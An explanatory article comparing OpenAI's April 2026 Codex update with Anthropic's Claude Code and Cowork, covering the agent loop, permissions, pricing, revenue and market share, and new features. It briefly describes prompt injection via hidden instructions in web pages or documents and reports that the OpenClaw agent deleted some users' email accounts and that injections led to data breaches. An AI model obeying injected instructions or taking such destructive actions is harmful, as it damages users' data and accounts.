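# OpenAI's April 2026 Codex update and its race with Anthropic's Claude Code

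## What are Codex, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and how do they work?

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until a task is done. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes Codex, and its rival Anthropic makes Claude Code. Anthropic also makes Claude Cowork, which uses the same underlying system as Claude Code but has a simpler interface for people who do not program.

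On 16 April 2026 OpenAI released an update that took Codex well beyond programming. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, the same day. Much of the press reported the update as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic. Whether that was right depends partly on what each company was already selling and on how the products work underneath. Codex, Claude Code and Claude Cowork all work in nearly the same way.

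Users hand an agent work that they would otherwise do themselves with the help of an ordinary chatbot's answers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI and three business schools, draws roughly this distinction and describes it as a matter of degree. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex involved at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of those in ChatGPT.

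### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file or start a program, it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude Opus is one of the models that run inside it. OpenAI uses the name Codex for both its harness and some of its models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the loop in detail. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the folder in which the agent is working. The model then writes either a final reply or a tool call, which is a short structured request to run a particular tool, for example a command that lists the files in a folder. If it writes a tool call,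 the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call, and then control returns to the user.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". (Tests are programs that check whether other code works correctly, and auth.ts is a file of code.) On the first pass, the model requests a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it, and three tests fail. On the second pass, the model asks to read two files, the faulty code and the tests. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth pass contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

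The user never said which files to open or which commands to run. Unlike a fixed script, the model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. If the first command had shown a missing software package instead of three failures, the model would have taken a different second step.

Anthropic and OpenAI define "turn" differently, which causes confusion when people compare the two products. Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the example above has four. Bolin would count it as one, because at OpenAI a turn runs from the user's message to the final reply, regardless of how many tool calls it includes.

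The harness also controls what the model may do without asking. When OpenAI released its desktop app in February 2026, Codex could by default edit files only in its working folder or branch, and it had to ask before running commands that needed extra permissions, such as network access. Claude Code has several modes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In the strictest mode for everyday work, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo changes to files, but not actions on remote systems, such as a message to a database.

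Users can extend both agents with skills and MCP servers. A skill is a reusable set of written instructions for a kind of task, such as writing release notes in a team's preferred style. Claude Code keeps only a short description of each skill in context and loads the full text when a task needs it. An MCP server uses a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, to let an agent read from or act in another service. In Bolin's example, a weather server adds a forecast tool to the model's list of tools. Bolin warns that the sandbox that restricts Codex's own shell commands does not cover MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

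### Tokens, limits and prices

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. Since the harness sends the whole history back on every pass, a long task can fill the window. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. This can lose details, so Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads each time.

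Sending everything again with each call also raises the cost. Suppose a task starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000 more. The twentieth call sends 48,000 tokens, and the twenty calls together send 580,000. The total grows with the square of the number of calls. Both companies reduce this cost with caching, which lets the model reuse its earlier computation for any unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin writes that when caching succeeds, the cost of running the model grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

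The model behind the first version of Claude Code cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. At that price, the 580,000 input tokens would cost $1.74 before any caching discount. Small jobs cost far less. The sample output in Anthropic's documentation for a test-fixing agent shows a charge of about three cents. In an OpenAI demonstration, Codex used more than 7 million tokens to build a racing game.

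Developers who connect to the models directly pay by the token in this way, while subscribers pay a flat fee. In January 2026, Anthropic's Pro plan cost $20 a month and its Max plans cost $100 or $200. Codex comes with a paid ChatGPT subscription. Employers buy access too, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page lists a team plan at $20 per seat a month. Because the companies' costs rise with every token but the fee doesn't, both set usage limits, which cap how much a subscriber can use an agent in a given period. Codex subscribers who reach the limit can buy extra credits.

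OpenAI has also loosened its limits to attract users. When it launched the cloud version of Codex in May 2025, it promised subscribers "generous access at no additional cost" for some weeks before metering began. In February 2026 it doubled the limits on paid plans and opened Codex to people on the free plan, both for a limited time.

### Why a coding agent can do office work

An agent that can read files, change them and run commands, as it did to fix the failing tests, can also do a good deal of work unrelated to software. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex product at OpenAI, made this point in an interview reported in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026, Fortune). He said the agent consists of the model and a harness that lets it reach the user's files, and added, "There's very little that is specific to coding." A spreadsheet, for example, is a file, and a short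 program can total its columns or merge it with another. If someone asks for a list of expenses from a set of screenshots, the agent follows the same loop as before, listing the folder, reading the images, writing the spreadsheet and checking it, without the user having to see any code.

Sottiaux had a product to sell, but users had reached the same conclusion before he said it. Anthropic wrote in its *Cowork* (2026) announcement that it built the product after seeing developers use Claude Code for programming and then "for almost everything else". The independent programmer and blogger Simon Willison had long thought of Claude Code as a general agent disguised as a developer tool. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) described how he pointed Cowork at a folder of blog drafts on the day it came out and asked which recent, unpublished ones were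 closest to ready. The agent found 46 drafts from the previous three months, searched his website 44 times to see which had already appeared, and recommended three. Willison called it a good response, although one of the three had already been published elsewhere and he had never meant it for the blog.

No test would have caught that slip, and this is a real difference between office work and programming. An agent writing code can keep repeating the loop until an automatic check passes. Nobody can run a command to find out whether a memo is right, so although Sottiaux's remark holds for the harness, a person still has to judge the result. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, cites her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, who argues along these lines that other kinds of knowledge work may prove harder to automate. The usage data fit his view so far. Johnston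 and colleagues found that in mid-2026 software still made up the largest share of Codex tasks in every group of users they studied, including OpenAI's own staff.

Safety is the other difficulty. Sottiaux said his hopes for non-technical users depended on sandboxing the agent properly. An agent can delete files if it misreads an instruction. An attacker can also manipulate it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Anthropic warned Cowork users of both dangers and advised them to watch for suspicious behaviour. Willison thought it unfair to ask that of non-programmers.

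### From the command line to the desktop

Anthropic released Claude Code first, on 24 February 2025, as a limited research preview (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers used its models for coding. General release followed on 22 May 2025. By then, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement, Claude Code also worked inside two popular families of code editor, and developers could build their own agents on its core.

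OpenAI responded to the preview within two months by releasing Codex CLI, a command-line agent, on 16 April 2025, a year to the day before the update discussed here. The program runs on the user's own machine and calls OpenAI's models in the cloud. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, wrote that it "Looks like their version of Claude Code", so Codex has been seen as the follower since its launch. Unlike Anthropic at the time, OpenAI published its agent's code under an open-source licence. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, called Codex CLI OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019. OpenAI had previously used the name Codex for a code model that it retired in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex*.

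A month later, on 16 May 2025, OpenAI announced a version that runs in the cloud instead of on the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent works in an isolated container with a copy of the user's code, typically takes between one and 30 minutes per task, and can handle many tasks at once. Codex left preview on 6 October 2025. By then developers could use it in their editor, in the terminal or in the cloud through a single ChatGPT account, and from 20 October cloud tasks counted towards their usage, according to OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025).

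Anthropic was the first of the two to target people who do not program. On 12 January 2026 it launched Cowork as a new tab in its Mac desktop app, at first only for Max subscribers. The user chooses a folder, and the agent can read, edit and create files there. Willison described it as ordinary Claude Code in "a less intimidating default interface", with limits on its access already set up for the user. That would explain how Anthropic built it so quickly. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team took about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code. Anthropic extended Cowork to Pro subscribers on 16 January, to team and enterprise customers on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February.

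Willison had written that he would be very surprised if OpenAI did not follow. On 2 February 2026, three weeks after Cowork, OpenAI released a Codex desktop app for the Mac, with a Windows version on 4 March. Most of OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) addresses programmers who want to run several agents on the same code without conflicts, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Codex app*, saw mainly a good interface over the existing command-line agent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app*, described the app as similar to Cowork and likewise designed for people outside software development, and some of its features fit that description. It had a separate screen for skills, with ready-made ones for spreadsheets and documents, and it added automations, which are tasks the agent runs on a schedule. OpenAI wrote that Codex was turning into an agent that "uses code to get work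 done on your computer". The automations still ran only while the computer was open, a restriction OpenAI said it was working to remove.

### OpenClaw and the always-on assistant

By then many people had tried OpenClaw, an agent that seemed always to be at work. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, introduced it in November 2025. It is an open-source harness that works with any company's model. Reuters (2026) reported that its fans said it could keep up with email, deal with insurers and check in for flights. It received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and according to Steinberger it drew two million visitors in one week.

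OpenClaw had ties to both rivals. Steinberger first named it Clawdbot, but changed the name after Anthropic threatened legal action over its similarity to Claude, according to *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (Ha, 2026). He said he had built the whole tool with Codex, but he recommended running it with Anthropic's Claude Opus. On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company to work on "the next generation of personal agents". OpenClaw passed to a foundation, with OpenAI's continued support.

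Kahn connects OpenClaw's popularity with a rush of similar products, including Perplexity's Computer and Microsoft's Copilot Tasks. Cowork fits that story less well, since Anthropic said it grew out of how its customers were using Claude Code. OpenAI's Sottiaux called OpenClaw "a magical experience" but, with good reason, did not think everyone should run it unchecked. Security researchers had found serious flaws in it, prompt injections had led to data breaches, and some users reported that it had deleted email accounts. He told Kahn that OpenAI wanted to package the same idea more safely, as an "always-on personal agent" that anyone could use.

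## Why was the update reported as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic?

Journalists, not OpenAI, described the update as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement of 16 April, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), describes the new features and says that more than 3 million developers use Codex every week, but it does not mention any rival. The journalists were largely right, though Codex was in better shape than the phrase "catching up" suggests. The best evidence for their view is what OpenAI's executives had told staff over the previous month.

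### The coverage on 16 April

The Verge called the update "a direct shot" at Claude Code in its headline, but its reporting was more restrained. The long extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Big Codex Update Is a Direct Shot At Claude Code* lists the new features and credits the details to OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI had set no date for extending computer use beyond the Mac. Computer use lets an agent operate ordinary programs by seeing the screen, clicking and typing. TechRadar's *Codex can now operate your computer alongside you* also has "major shot at Claude Code" in its headline, but the article itself doesn't mention Claude or Anthropic.

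SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex's agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) described OpenAI as "hitting back" and said that some of the features "seem to mimic recent additions to Claude Code". Its example was computer control, which Anthropic had added to Claude Code and Cowork the month before. Anthropic's earlier release doesn't establish that OpenAI copied the feature. SiliconANGLE also wrote that many people thought OpenAI was in danger of losing its lead in users, but it didn't name any of them. ChatGPT did lead among consumers, but OpenAI probably didn't lead in coding agents. Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, put the number of Codex users in January at 40% of Claude Code's.

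The German site heise online ran a similar headline, *OpenAI counters Anthropic with major Codex update*. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) instead opens with the features and OpenAI's plan for a "super app", and does not mention Anthropic in its first paragraphs.

The story that OpenAI was trying to catch up was already three months old when the Codex update was announced in April. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) appeared on 16 January, and its author, a Codex user, had moved most of their coding to Claude Code. On 25 March, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described the company as "playing catch-up" on agents. Reporters could therefore describe the Codex update the same way without any inside knowledge.

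### Revenue and customers before the update

Claude Code was earning more than Codex. On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion. That figure had more than doubled in six weeks, and over half of it came from enterprise customers. Asplund puts the Codex figure at $1 billion in January.

Those figures make Claude Code look two and a half times as large as Codex, but they come from different months. By Asplund's numbers, Claude Code was at only $1.25 billion at the end of 2025, so its lead in early January was probably much smaller. Codex's revenue is also hard to estimate because it depends on how much of each ChatGPT subscription is counted. Claude Code's revenue has the same problem, although Anthropic at least has its own usage records to work from. Claude Code was clearly ahead, but the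 size of its lead is uncertain.

Much of the evidence on customers comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment and publishes research on what its clients buy. Kahn, citing Ramp, reported that Anthropic's share of businesses' AI chatbot invoices rose from just over 10% to more than 60% in the year to February, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%.

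OpenAI still had the most business customers in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, which found that 24.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic that month. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* put OpenAI's lead at less than five percentage points in March.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January | 36% | 20% |
| February | about 35% | 24.4% |
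| March | 35.2% | 30.6% |

Invoice shares add up to 100% across all vendors, but adoption rates can overlap because a firm that pays both companies counts towards both rates. Many firms paid both. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), the source of the January figures, reported that about 79% of OpenAI's customers also paid for Anthropic. That can't be right, because those customers would make up about 28% of all the firms, and only 20% paid for Anthropic. The figure would be possible if it were the share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI.

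Ramp also found that firms buying AI for the first time chose Anthropic over OpenAI about 70% of the time. Together with the table, this suggests that new buyers were going to Anthropic while most of OpenAI's existing customers stayed. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, predicted that Anthropic would take the lead within two months. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that it did so in April.

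Ramp's data record payments, which are more reliable than survey answers, and cover more than 50,000 American businesses, from dentists' offices to Visa. But Ramp acknowledges that its customers are growing faster than the average firm and adopt new technology sooner. This probably skews the data towards Anthropic, which already led in March among software, finance and professional services firms and among those with venture capital backing. The data also exclude free tools and employees' personal accounts, and counting these would favour OpenAI.

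Ramp's adoption figures don't separate Codex from ChatGPT or Claude Code from Claude, which is their biggest limitation for judging the Codex update. A firm that buys ChatGPT for its marketing staff counts the same as one that buys it so that engineers can use Codex. The figures also don't show how much each paying firm spends. A December 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Axios cited, put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%, but it counted only direct access for developers and left out subscriptions. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

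### Why coding agents bring in so much revenue

A coding agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. The twenty-call task in the earlier example cost $1.74. Running twenty such tasks every working day would cost a developer about $700 a month, before any caching discount and not counting the model's output. A $20 monthly chat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses it.

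The extra use helps the seller only if the customer pays for it. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) described a shift from contracts priced per employee to bills that vary with use, and found that average monthly spending on AI tokens had grown thirteenfold since January 2025. A customer billed by use can spend many times more without the seller finding a new buyer. Anthropic said it had about a dozen customers spending more than $1 million a year in early 2024 and more than 500 two years later.

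Asplund uses this difference to explain why Anthropic's revenue grew so much faster than OpenAI's in early 2026. He estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $20 billion to $25 billion by February, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion by March. ChatGPT's fixed-price subscriptions gave OpenAI little room to earn more from people who were already paying. Coding can't account for all of Anthropic's growth, since Claude Code made up less than a fifth of the company's $14 billion in annualised revenue in February, but that share excludes developers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools.

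On the day of the update, OpenAI also introduced pay-as-you-go pricing for Codex on its Business and Enterprise plans, according to SiliconANGLE. The pricing change attracted less attention than the agent's ability to move its own cursor, but it is more directly related to the revenue gap.

### OpenAI's "code red" and the end of Sora

People have called two episodes at OpenAI a "code red", and accounts of the Codex update can easily confuse them. The first, in December 2025, was about ChatGPT's competition with Google's Gemini. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused other projects to improve ChatGPT and the models behind it, and planned to end the effort in late January. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the label was meant to show staff where to put their resources.

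The second was about Anthropic. In mid-March 2026 Simo told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should serve as a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not afford to be "distracted by side quests". She added, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red." The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* relays its account. CNBC also reported that Simo had told staff the company was turning towards coding and business users. The remarks come from press reports, not from OpenAI, but they are the most direct evidence of motive, because in them a senior executive named Anthropic as a reason to change course a month before the update.

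The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) was unimpressed by the new focus and wrote that it was still unclear what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be. OpenAI had spent the previous year launching app platforms, a browser and a social video app, which he saw as attempts to find something more durable than a model that rivals could match.

On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app and one of its most visible side projects, and it later set 26 April as the app's last day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. OpenAI explained, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs* (2026), that choosing carefully where to use its computing power would let it "deliver more efficiently to enterprises and developers". How much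 it saved is unclear. Tech Newsday puts Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day and Asplund at $15 million.

Pressure from Anthropic was only one reason to close Sora. Its downloads had fallen 45% by January, and it had drawn complaints over deepfakes and videos of dead celebrities. Closing it also removed a source of copyright claims before OpenAI sold shares to the public. OpenAI assigned the Sora team to research on simulating the physical world for robotics, rather than to Codex. The closure supports the claim that OpenAI moved computing power towards coding and business products, but it doesn't show how much went to Codex.

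### The April memo

On Sunday 12 April, four days before the update, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a memo that attacked Anthropic by name. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quotes her claim that Anthropic's story rested on fear and the belief that AI belonged in the hands of "a small group of elites". Much of the memo was about distribution. Dresser wrote that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had limited its ability to reach business customers, many of whom used Amazon's cloud, and that demand through a new partnership with Amazon was "frankly staggering".

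Dresser also acknowledged in the memo that Anthropic's early focus on coding had given it a head start, The Decoder reported. But Dresser argued that this focus would become a weakness as AI spread from developers to every other team in a company. Dresser also said Anthropic had made a "strategic mistake" by not securing enough computing power, which left its customers with slowdowns and outages. The Codex update fits the first argument closely, since it extended a coding tool to other kinds of work. Anthropic had been doing the same with Cowork since January, though, so its focus was no longer as narrow as Dresser suggested.

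Ben Thompson discussed the memo on 14 April in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business. According to a reader's published notes on Thompson's *OpenAI's Memos, Frontier, Amazon and Anthropic* (2026), he noticed that the memo opened by giving models' raw capability less emphasis than how well they fit a customer's work, and took this as a sign that OpenAI did not think it was winning on capability.

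In her most specific accusation, Dresser wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue figure was about $8 billion too high (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*). The dispute is about how to count sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost, or record only the $80 it receives. Dresser said that Anthropic counted the full amount. According to Asplund, OpenAI counted only what it received from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

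Which company looks larger depends on how sales are counted. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion leaves $22 billion, against $25 billion for OpenAI. If both companies count sales in full, Asplund's estimate for OpenAI rises to about $35 billion, against Anthropic's $30 billion. Anthropic is ahead only when its full figure is compared with OpenAI's reduced one. These numbers are rough. The $8 billion comes from a rival's sales chief, and Asplund's figure for OpenAI is a month older than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI was behind in coding and growing much more slowly than Anthropic, but the figures suggest that it was probably not behind in total revenue in early April.

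### Was Codex already catching up?

Codex was growing fast well before the 16 April update. Its weekly users had more than tripled in about a month to reach 1.6 million in early March, and there were more than 3 million in early April, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026). Asplund estimates that Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026, which suggests that OpenAI was behind but had begun catching up months before the update.

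Sottiaux, the head of Codex, played down the idea of an emergency. When Kahn asked whether the "code red" had changed how his team worked, he answered that Codex was "a really small team" that had been "saying no to a lot of things from the get-go". Kahn spoke to him in late February, about three weeks before Simo's remarks about Anthropic, so the question was almost certainly about the December code red over ChatGPT, and his answer probably doesn't contradict Simo. Sottiaux also told Kahn that Codex was "becoming the standard agent" OpenAI would offer across businesses, including to staff without technical skills. OpenAI therefore already planned to take Codex beyond programming before the March meeting, though not before Anthropic had released Cowork.

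OpenAI's leaders also denied that their product was inferior. At the briefing for the Codex desktop app on 2 February, a reporter asked about Claude Code's momentum. Sottiaux replied that rival models might need "a lot more handholding", and Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, said OpenAI's model was the strongest "by far" for complex work, according to Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*. Both were promoting a launch, but Kharazian, who sells neither product, expressed a similar, milder view a few weeks later. He called Codex and Claude Code roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. He was puzzled that businesses kept choosing Anthropic even though it charged more and could not meet demand, and tentatively suggested that they did so because Claude had become cool.

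## What did the update add, and how much of it did Claude already do?

Claude already did most of what the update added to Codex. Anthropic had let Claude Code and Cowork control a user's desktop since 23 March, launched scheduled cloud jobs for Claude Code on 14 April, and offered plugins made of the same parts as OpenAI's. Codex's two clear advantages on 16 April were that it could generate images and use desktop apps in the background while the user worked in others. Its automations could also return to an old conversation days later, whereas Anthropic's cloud jobs started afresh each time.

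### Using a Mac in the background

Background computer use lets Codex operate ordinary programs with its own cursor, so the user can keep working in other apps. OpenAI said several agents could do this at once on one Mac. It recommended the feature for testing apps and for working in programs without an API, the interface that normally lets other programs send them requests.

OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the feature's documentation, includes a sample request for Codex to open an app, reproduce a bug in the onboarding screens, fix the code, and go through the same screens again after each change. Automated tests can miss this kind of bug. For example, every test might pass even though a button sits half off the screen, whereas with computer use Codex can look at the button and click it.

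Much of Codex's computer-use feature came from Sky, a Mac assistant that OpenAI acquired in 2025 along with its team. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* (17 April), whose writer had tested Sky before the acquisition, reports finding a program named SkyComputerUseClient inside Codex's plugin folder. According to the review, most such agents take screenshots and simulate clicks at particular points, with some help from AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling apps. Codex mainly reads the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and fields in a window, and uses the other approach only as a fallback. macOS provides the tree for screen readers and other assistive software. The model receives a Play button, for example, as a named item instead of pixels. However, the tree can be very long, and the item the agent needs may be 20 levels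 deep.

One detail in the review supports this account. The reviewer found that Codex ran much faster on simple desktop tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small model that OpenAI had launched in February as text-only. A text-only model could work from the tree but hardly from screenshots.

The reviewer asked Codex and Perplexity's agent to play the latest album by a masked band from Quebec, claiming to have forgotten the band's name. Both agents identified the band, but only Codex managed to press Play. Codex also scrolled through Slack, a social media app and a news reader at the same time and summarized all three. In a job that was still running after six hours, it installed dozens of small automation scripts and opened each one to see whether it worked. The reviewer judged it slower than a skilled person but better than any other computer-use tool they had tried, including Anthropic's.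 They had used it for a day, and the review's only side-by-side test was against Perplexity.

Anthropic had released its version 24 days before the update. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced it as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers in Claude Code and Cowork. It worked only on Macs at first and reached Windows on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Anthropic had acquired some of the technology by buying the startup Vercept, whose team shipped the feature less than four weeks after joining.

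However, Claude took over the screen while it worked. When computer use came to the Claude Code command line around the end of March, Claude hid the user's other apps and only one session at a time could control the machine, according to The Tech Outlook's *Computer use feature now available in Claude Code CLI*. The user couldn't easily use the computer while Claude was working. Anthropic later made background windows the default on recent versions of macOS, according to its updated help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

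Anthropic's Dispatch, released in mid-March, gave Claude one advantage by letting users assign a task from their phone and find the finished work on their computer. Codex gained something similar in May, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). Later that month, it could also use apps on a Mac with the screen off and locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

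### GPT-5.4, not GPT-5.5

Codex users can choose their model, but on the day of the update OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 for most tasks. A March entry in the *Codex changelog* describes it as the first general-purpose model in Codex with built-in computer-use abilities. The MacStories reviewer found it "kind of slow" and could see it reasoning about the accessibility tree.

Some later reviews name GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI released that model on 23 April, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code vs Codex in April 2026*, so those reviews describe the app at least a week after the update. Noreika (2026), in *Codex vs Claude Code Upgrades*, mistakenly presents the older GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, as the model "under the hood". Users could still select it in April, but OpenAI had been recommending its successor for over a month.

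### A browser for checking web pages

The update put a small web browser inside the Codex app. Someone building a website can open the page next to the conversation, click on whatever looks wrong and attach a comment saying, for example, that a button spills over its edge on a phone. When the user asks Codex to address the comments, it changes the code.

According to the changelog, users could open and comment on local pages, meaning those that a developer runs on their own machine for testing, and any public page that needed no login. OpenAI did not announce that Codex itself could click through pages in the browser until the GPT-5.5 release, and even then only local ones. Early reports disagreed about what the browser could do. SiliconANGLE wrote that users could tell it to perform tasks over the web, while MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex “Superapp” Update with Computer Use, Automations,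 Built-In Browser*, published on launch day, described it as limited to local sites.

The browser also had no access to the user's cookies, extensions or open tabs, according to OpenAI's *In-app browser*. Codex had to operate the user's ordinary browser through computer use for anything behind a login, until OpenAI released a Chrome extension in May. The built-in browser later gained support for multiple tabs, downloads and logins that the user types into the page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

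Claude was not behind in this area, since Anthropic's March release already let it work in the user's own browser, with permission. Noreika also lists previews of local pages and PDFs among the features of the new Claude Code desktop app, released on 14 April. Anthropic's current documentation, *Desktop application*, describes a full browser pane in which Claude opens the site it is building, takes screenshots, fills in forms and fixes the faults it finds. It is unclear how much of that worked in April.

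### Plugins and memory

A plugin is a package of skills, app integrations and MCP servers that a user adds to an agent. OpenAI had introduced plugins to Codex in March, and the April update added "more than 90" others, including plugins for Microsoft's office programs, the project tracker Jira, the code reviewer CodeRabbit and the web host Render.

A Codex plugin is a folder containing a short file that describes it and, optionally, some skills and connection settings. A plugin for a project tracker might combine an MCP server that lets the agent read and edit tickets with a skill that explains how the team likes to word them. The total of 90 is a poor guide to quality, since some plugins may only connect to a service.

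Claude plugins bundle the same three components, as MacStories noted on the day of the update. Noreika's comparison of Codex's "90+ plugins" with Claude Code's "MCP integrations" is therefore misleading, because plugins are complete packages and MCP integrations are only one component. The two systems were similar enough that in June OpenAI added a tool for importing parts of a user's setup from Claude Code and Cowork.

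Memory, released as a preview, lets Codex keep preferences, corrections and facts from one session to the next. According to Vaughan's *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026), Codex waits until a thread (its term for a conversation) has been idle for a while, then reviews it, removes passwords and other secrets, and writes what seems worth keeping to a folder on the user's machine. It skips very short threads. Codex adds the saved entries to the prompts of later threads, so the model itself doesn't change.

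A memory entry might record that a project uses a particular testing tool, or that the user prefers short summaries. Users had to turn memory on. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a written instruction file, because memory is only a helpful extra. OpenAI combined memory with suggestions, so when the user opened the app, Codex could propose where to resume a project or point out comments in Google Docs that needed an answer.

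Memory is the hardest feature to compare. Claude Code users already had a file of lasting rules. Anthropic's current help page says that the cloud version of Cowork shares a memory with Claude's ordinary chat, but it isn't clear whether it did in April. MacStories had no firm view of Codex's memory, since a feature that learns over weeks is hard to demonstrate quickly.

### Automations that continue a conversation

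Codex had run scheduled tasks since February. The update let an automation return to an existing thread instead of starting a new one. It also let Codex schedule its own next run and continue a task for days or weeks. MacStories compared this to OpenClaw.

Suppose a developer is waiting for a colleague to approve a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Codex checks it in the evening, answers two comments and schedules another check for the morning. When it returns, it still has the comments and its replies in context. But a thread that has run for two weeks costs more to continue than a new one, and compaction may have removed some of the early details.

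In February these automations ran only while the user's computer was on, and OpenAI announced no change to that in April. Two days before the April update, Anthropic removed this restriction for Claude Code by launching Routines (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026), which it later renamed cloud scheduled tasks. A routine is a saved prompt with the code and connectors it needs. It runs on Anthropic's servers, so the user can close the laptop.

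A routine can start at a set time, on a request from another program, or in response to activity on GitHub. One of Anthropic's examples runs at 2 a.m. each night, takes the most urgent bug from a list, attempts a fix and prepares a pull request for a person to review. In another, a monitoring system detects an error and calls the routine, which looks for the cause before an engineer has opened the alert. Pro subscribers could run five routines a day, Max subscribers 15, and Team and Enterprise users 25, with more available for an extra charge. No routine could repeat more than once an hour.

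Routines don't remember earlier runs the way Codex threads do. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Automate work with routines*, every run starts a new session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two sessions. The launch post says that Claude keeps one session per pull request and feeds later updates into it, but the documentation is more detailed and is probably right. Starting afresh keeps the cost of each run low, but the prompt has to contain everything the agent needs to know.

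Anthropic had other ways to schedule work. Claude's desktop app could run scheduled tasks on the user's own machine, and the /loop command scheduled them within an open command-line session. In Cowork, users could ask Claude through Dispatch to check their email every morning. Each company could claim the better automation, depending on whether the job needed continuity or a computer that was always on.

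### Images and developer tools

Codex could now create and revise images with gpt-image-1.5, one of OpenAI's image models. OpenAI suggested using it for website and product mock-ups and game artwork. The benefit is that Codex can do the whole job in one workflow. For example, it can generate a game background, add it to the code, and take a screenshot to check whether the image is too dark.

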